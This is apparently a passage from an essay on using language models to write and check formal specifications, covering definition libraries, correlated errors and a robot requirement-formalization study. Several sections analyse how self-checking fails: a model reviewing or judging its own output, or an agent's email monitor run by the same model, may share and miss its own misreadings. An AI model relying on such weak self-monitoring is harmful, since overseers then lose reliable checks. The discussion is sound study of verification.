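A shared library could make specifications about the physical world shorter and easier to review too. The regulator's rule about outages depends on what "without power" means. If the voltage at someone's house drops from 230 to 150 volts, the lights may work while the fridge doesn't. A library could define "without power" once, with a voltage and a method of measurement, and every specification for a power grid could use that definition. Grid operators already have standards for much of this, which language models could translate into definitions for the library.

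Mathematicians can define "prime" however they like, but such a library's definition of "without power" would have to match what happens at real sockets. A proof can't establish that match, which is the job of Jackson's designations. The entries would also need ranges and dates. "Cars can brake at 4 m/s² or more on wet roads" might be true only of one country's cars in one year, so someone would have to keep measuring and warn everyone who relied on an old figure.

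A library for harm would be even harder to build, because the counterfactual and causal accounts give different answers in cases like Bob's. The library could include both definitions under different names, as mathematicians do with the several definitions of an integral, and each specification could state which it uses. Language models could help people choose by searching for cases in which two definitions conflict, but the choice would still be a moral and political one.

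### When one model writes everything

Language models make drafting easier, so it becomes practical to compare alternatives. If ten attempts at formalizing the two-hour rule produce both readings, a solver can find a day on which the readings give different results, and someone can describe that day to the regulator. Engineers could likewise ask for ten models of electricity demand, when few projects once had the resources for more than one.

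But comparing attempts reveals an ambiguity only if they interpret the request differently. If every attempt takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number, TiCoder will find no input that separates them, so it won't ask the user which meaning they intended. The same model may then write the specification, prove that the code meets it, and review the result, all based on the same misreading, without detecting that the user wanted something else.

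Suppose that a model misreads one requirement in ten when it writes the code. If the specification writer and the reviewer each make the same misreading independently, with probability one in ten, all three will agree on it for one requirement in 1,000. If each of them instead has an 80% chance of repeating a misreading that the first one made, this happens for

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4%

of requirements, or 64 in 1,000. As with the two landing conditions at Warsaw, three checks provide much less protection when they fail together.

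Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with specifications, but several results suggest it is a problem. In Wang and colleagues' study, the models were misled by a faulty program more often than they were too lax. When Amster and colleagues let the model that explains the formal statement also see the requirement, the share of errors their method caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. They also cite research showing that language models favour their own output when judging.

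A further test in *claimcheck* seems more reassuring, because using Gemini 3.7 Flash both to explain the statements and to judge them changed the scores by at most 1.1 points. But people had created the errors in this benchmark deliberately, for example by negating a statement, so the test can't show whether a model overlooks the kinds of mistake it makes itself. To find out, researchers could collect specifications that a model got wrong unintentionally, then compare how often that model and others notice the errors.

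Using models from different companies for each role may help, but the models learn from much of the same text and may interpret language in similar ways. A more independent check is to run the specification on examples that a person has labelled, which doesn't require interpreting the specification. Lahiri describes a specification by GPT-4 for finding the common elements of two arrays, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". An automated test using examples with known answers showed that the specification accepted the empty list as a result for any two arrays.

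### Robots, people and other open environments

Most of these measurements concern short functions or theorems. Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, come closer to the physical world. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on descriptions of three systems: a robot that delivers coffee, a robot that transports things under a person's guidance, and a factory line. The work has three steps, and they tested each one separately:

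1. **Extract the requirements from the description.** The researchers had written 71 requirements by hand, and the model missed 28 of them.
2. **Discard requirements that the formal model can't express.** The language model sorted 63 of the 71 correctly.
3. **Translate the rest into formal queries.** Of 72 queries, 69 were grammatical (95.8%) and 56 counted as correct (77.8%).

The first step was the weakest. For one of the systems, the language model left out battery charge and human fatigue. It also added plausible requirements that were not in the description, such as a safe following distance. An unnecessary requirement may do little harm, but if no requirement mentions fatigue, nobody will prove anything about it.

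The researchers gave each step correct input, so mistakes in one step could not affect the next. If the steps ran in sequence and their errors were independent, only about 44% of the requirements worth checking would end up as correct queries.

The second step can also hide a problem by discarding requirements that can't be verified. The formal model of the robots cannot detect physical damage, so the step would have to discard a requirement that the robot must not damage what it carries. That would be right for the verifier, but somebody should keep a list of the discarded requirements, since they may be among the things people care about most.

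The 77.8% in the third step also depends on a language model's judgement. Only 25 queries matched the researchers' own word for word. Another 31 counted as correct because a language model, apparently the same one that had written them, judged them equivalent. For the factory, it accepted all 25 queries that differed, which could mean that they were all correct or that the judging model made the same mistakes as the model that wrote them.

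The formal models of the robots and their surroundings came from the researchers' own modelling language, so the study tests only whether a language model can write R. The other studies don't test whether one can write W either. Wang and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to requirements with complex environmental assumptions, and contest problems have hardly any such assumptions. Lahiri lists even ordinary software with side effects as an open problem, and asks what a postcondition would mean for a program that responds to events as they arrive.

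*Agents as Software* (2026) proposes specifications for AI agents in which some terms are written in natural language. A rule could forbid any email for which a language model judges "this misleads the customer" to be true. Rules can then cover things that nobody can define formally. But the model becomes part of the trusted base, and if the agent also uses it to write the emails, it may fail to detect its own misleading statements.

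Accident reports don't fairly test whether language models can write environment assumptions, because a model may already have read them. If researchers described the A320's landing gear to a current model and asked when its signals would fail to show that the aircraft had landed, the model might mention a fast landing on a wet runway with one wheel in the air. But it has probably read about the Warsaw accident, just as Claude could recall old bugs in SQLite. A fair test would need a new system, a set of assumptions fixed at the start, and a few years of operation to see which turn out to be false.
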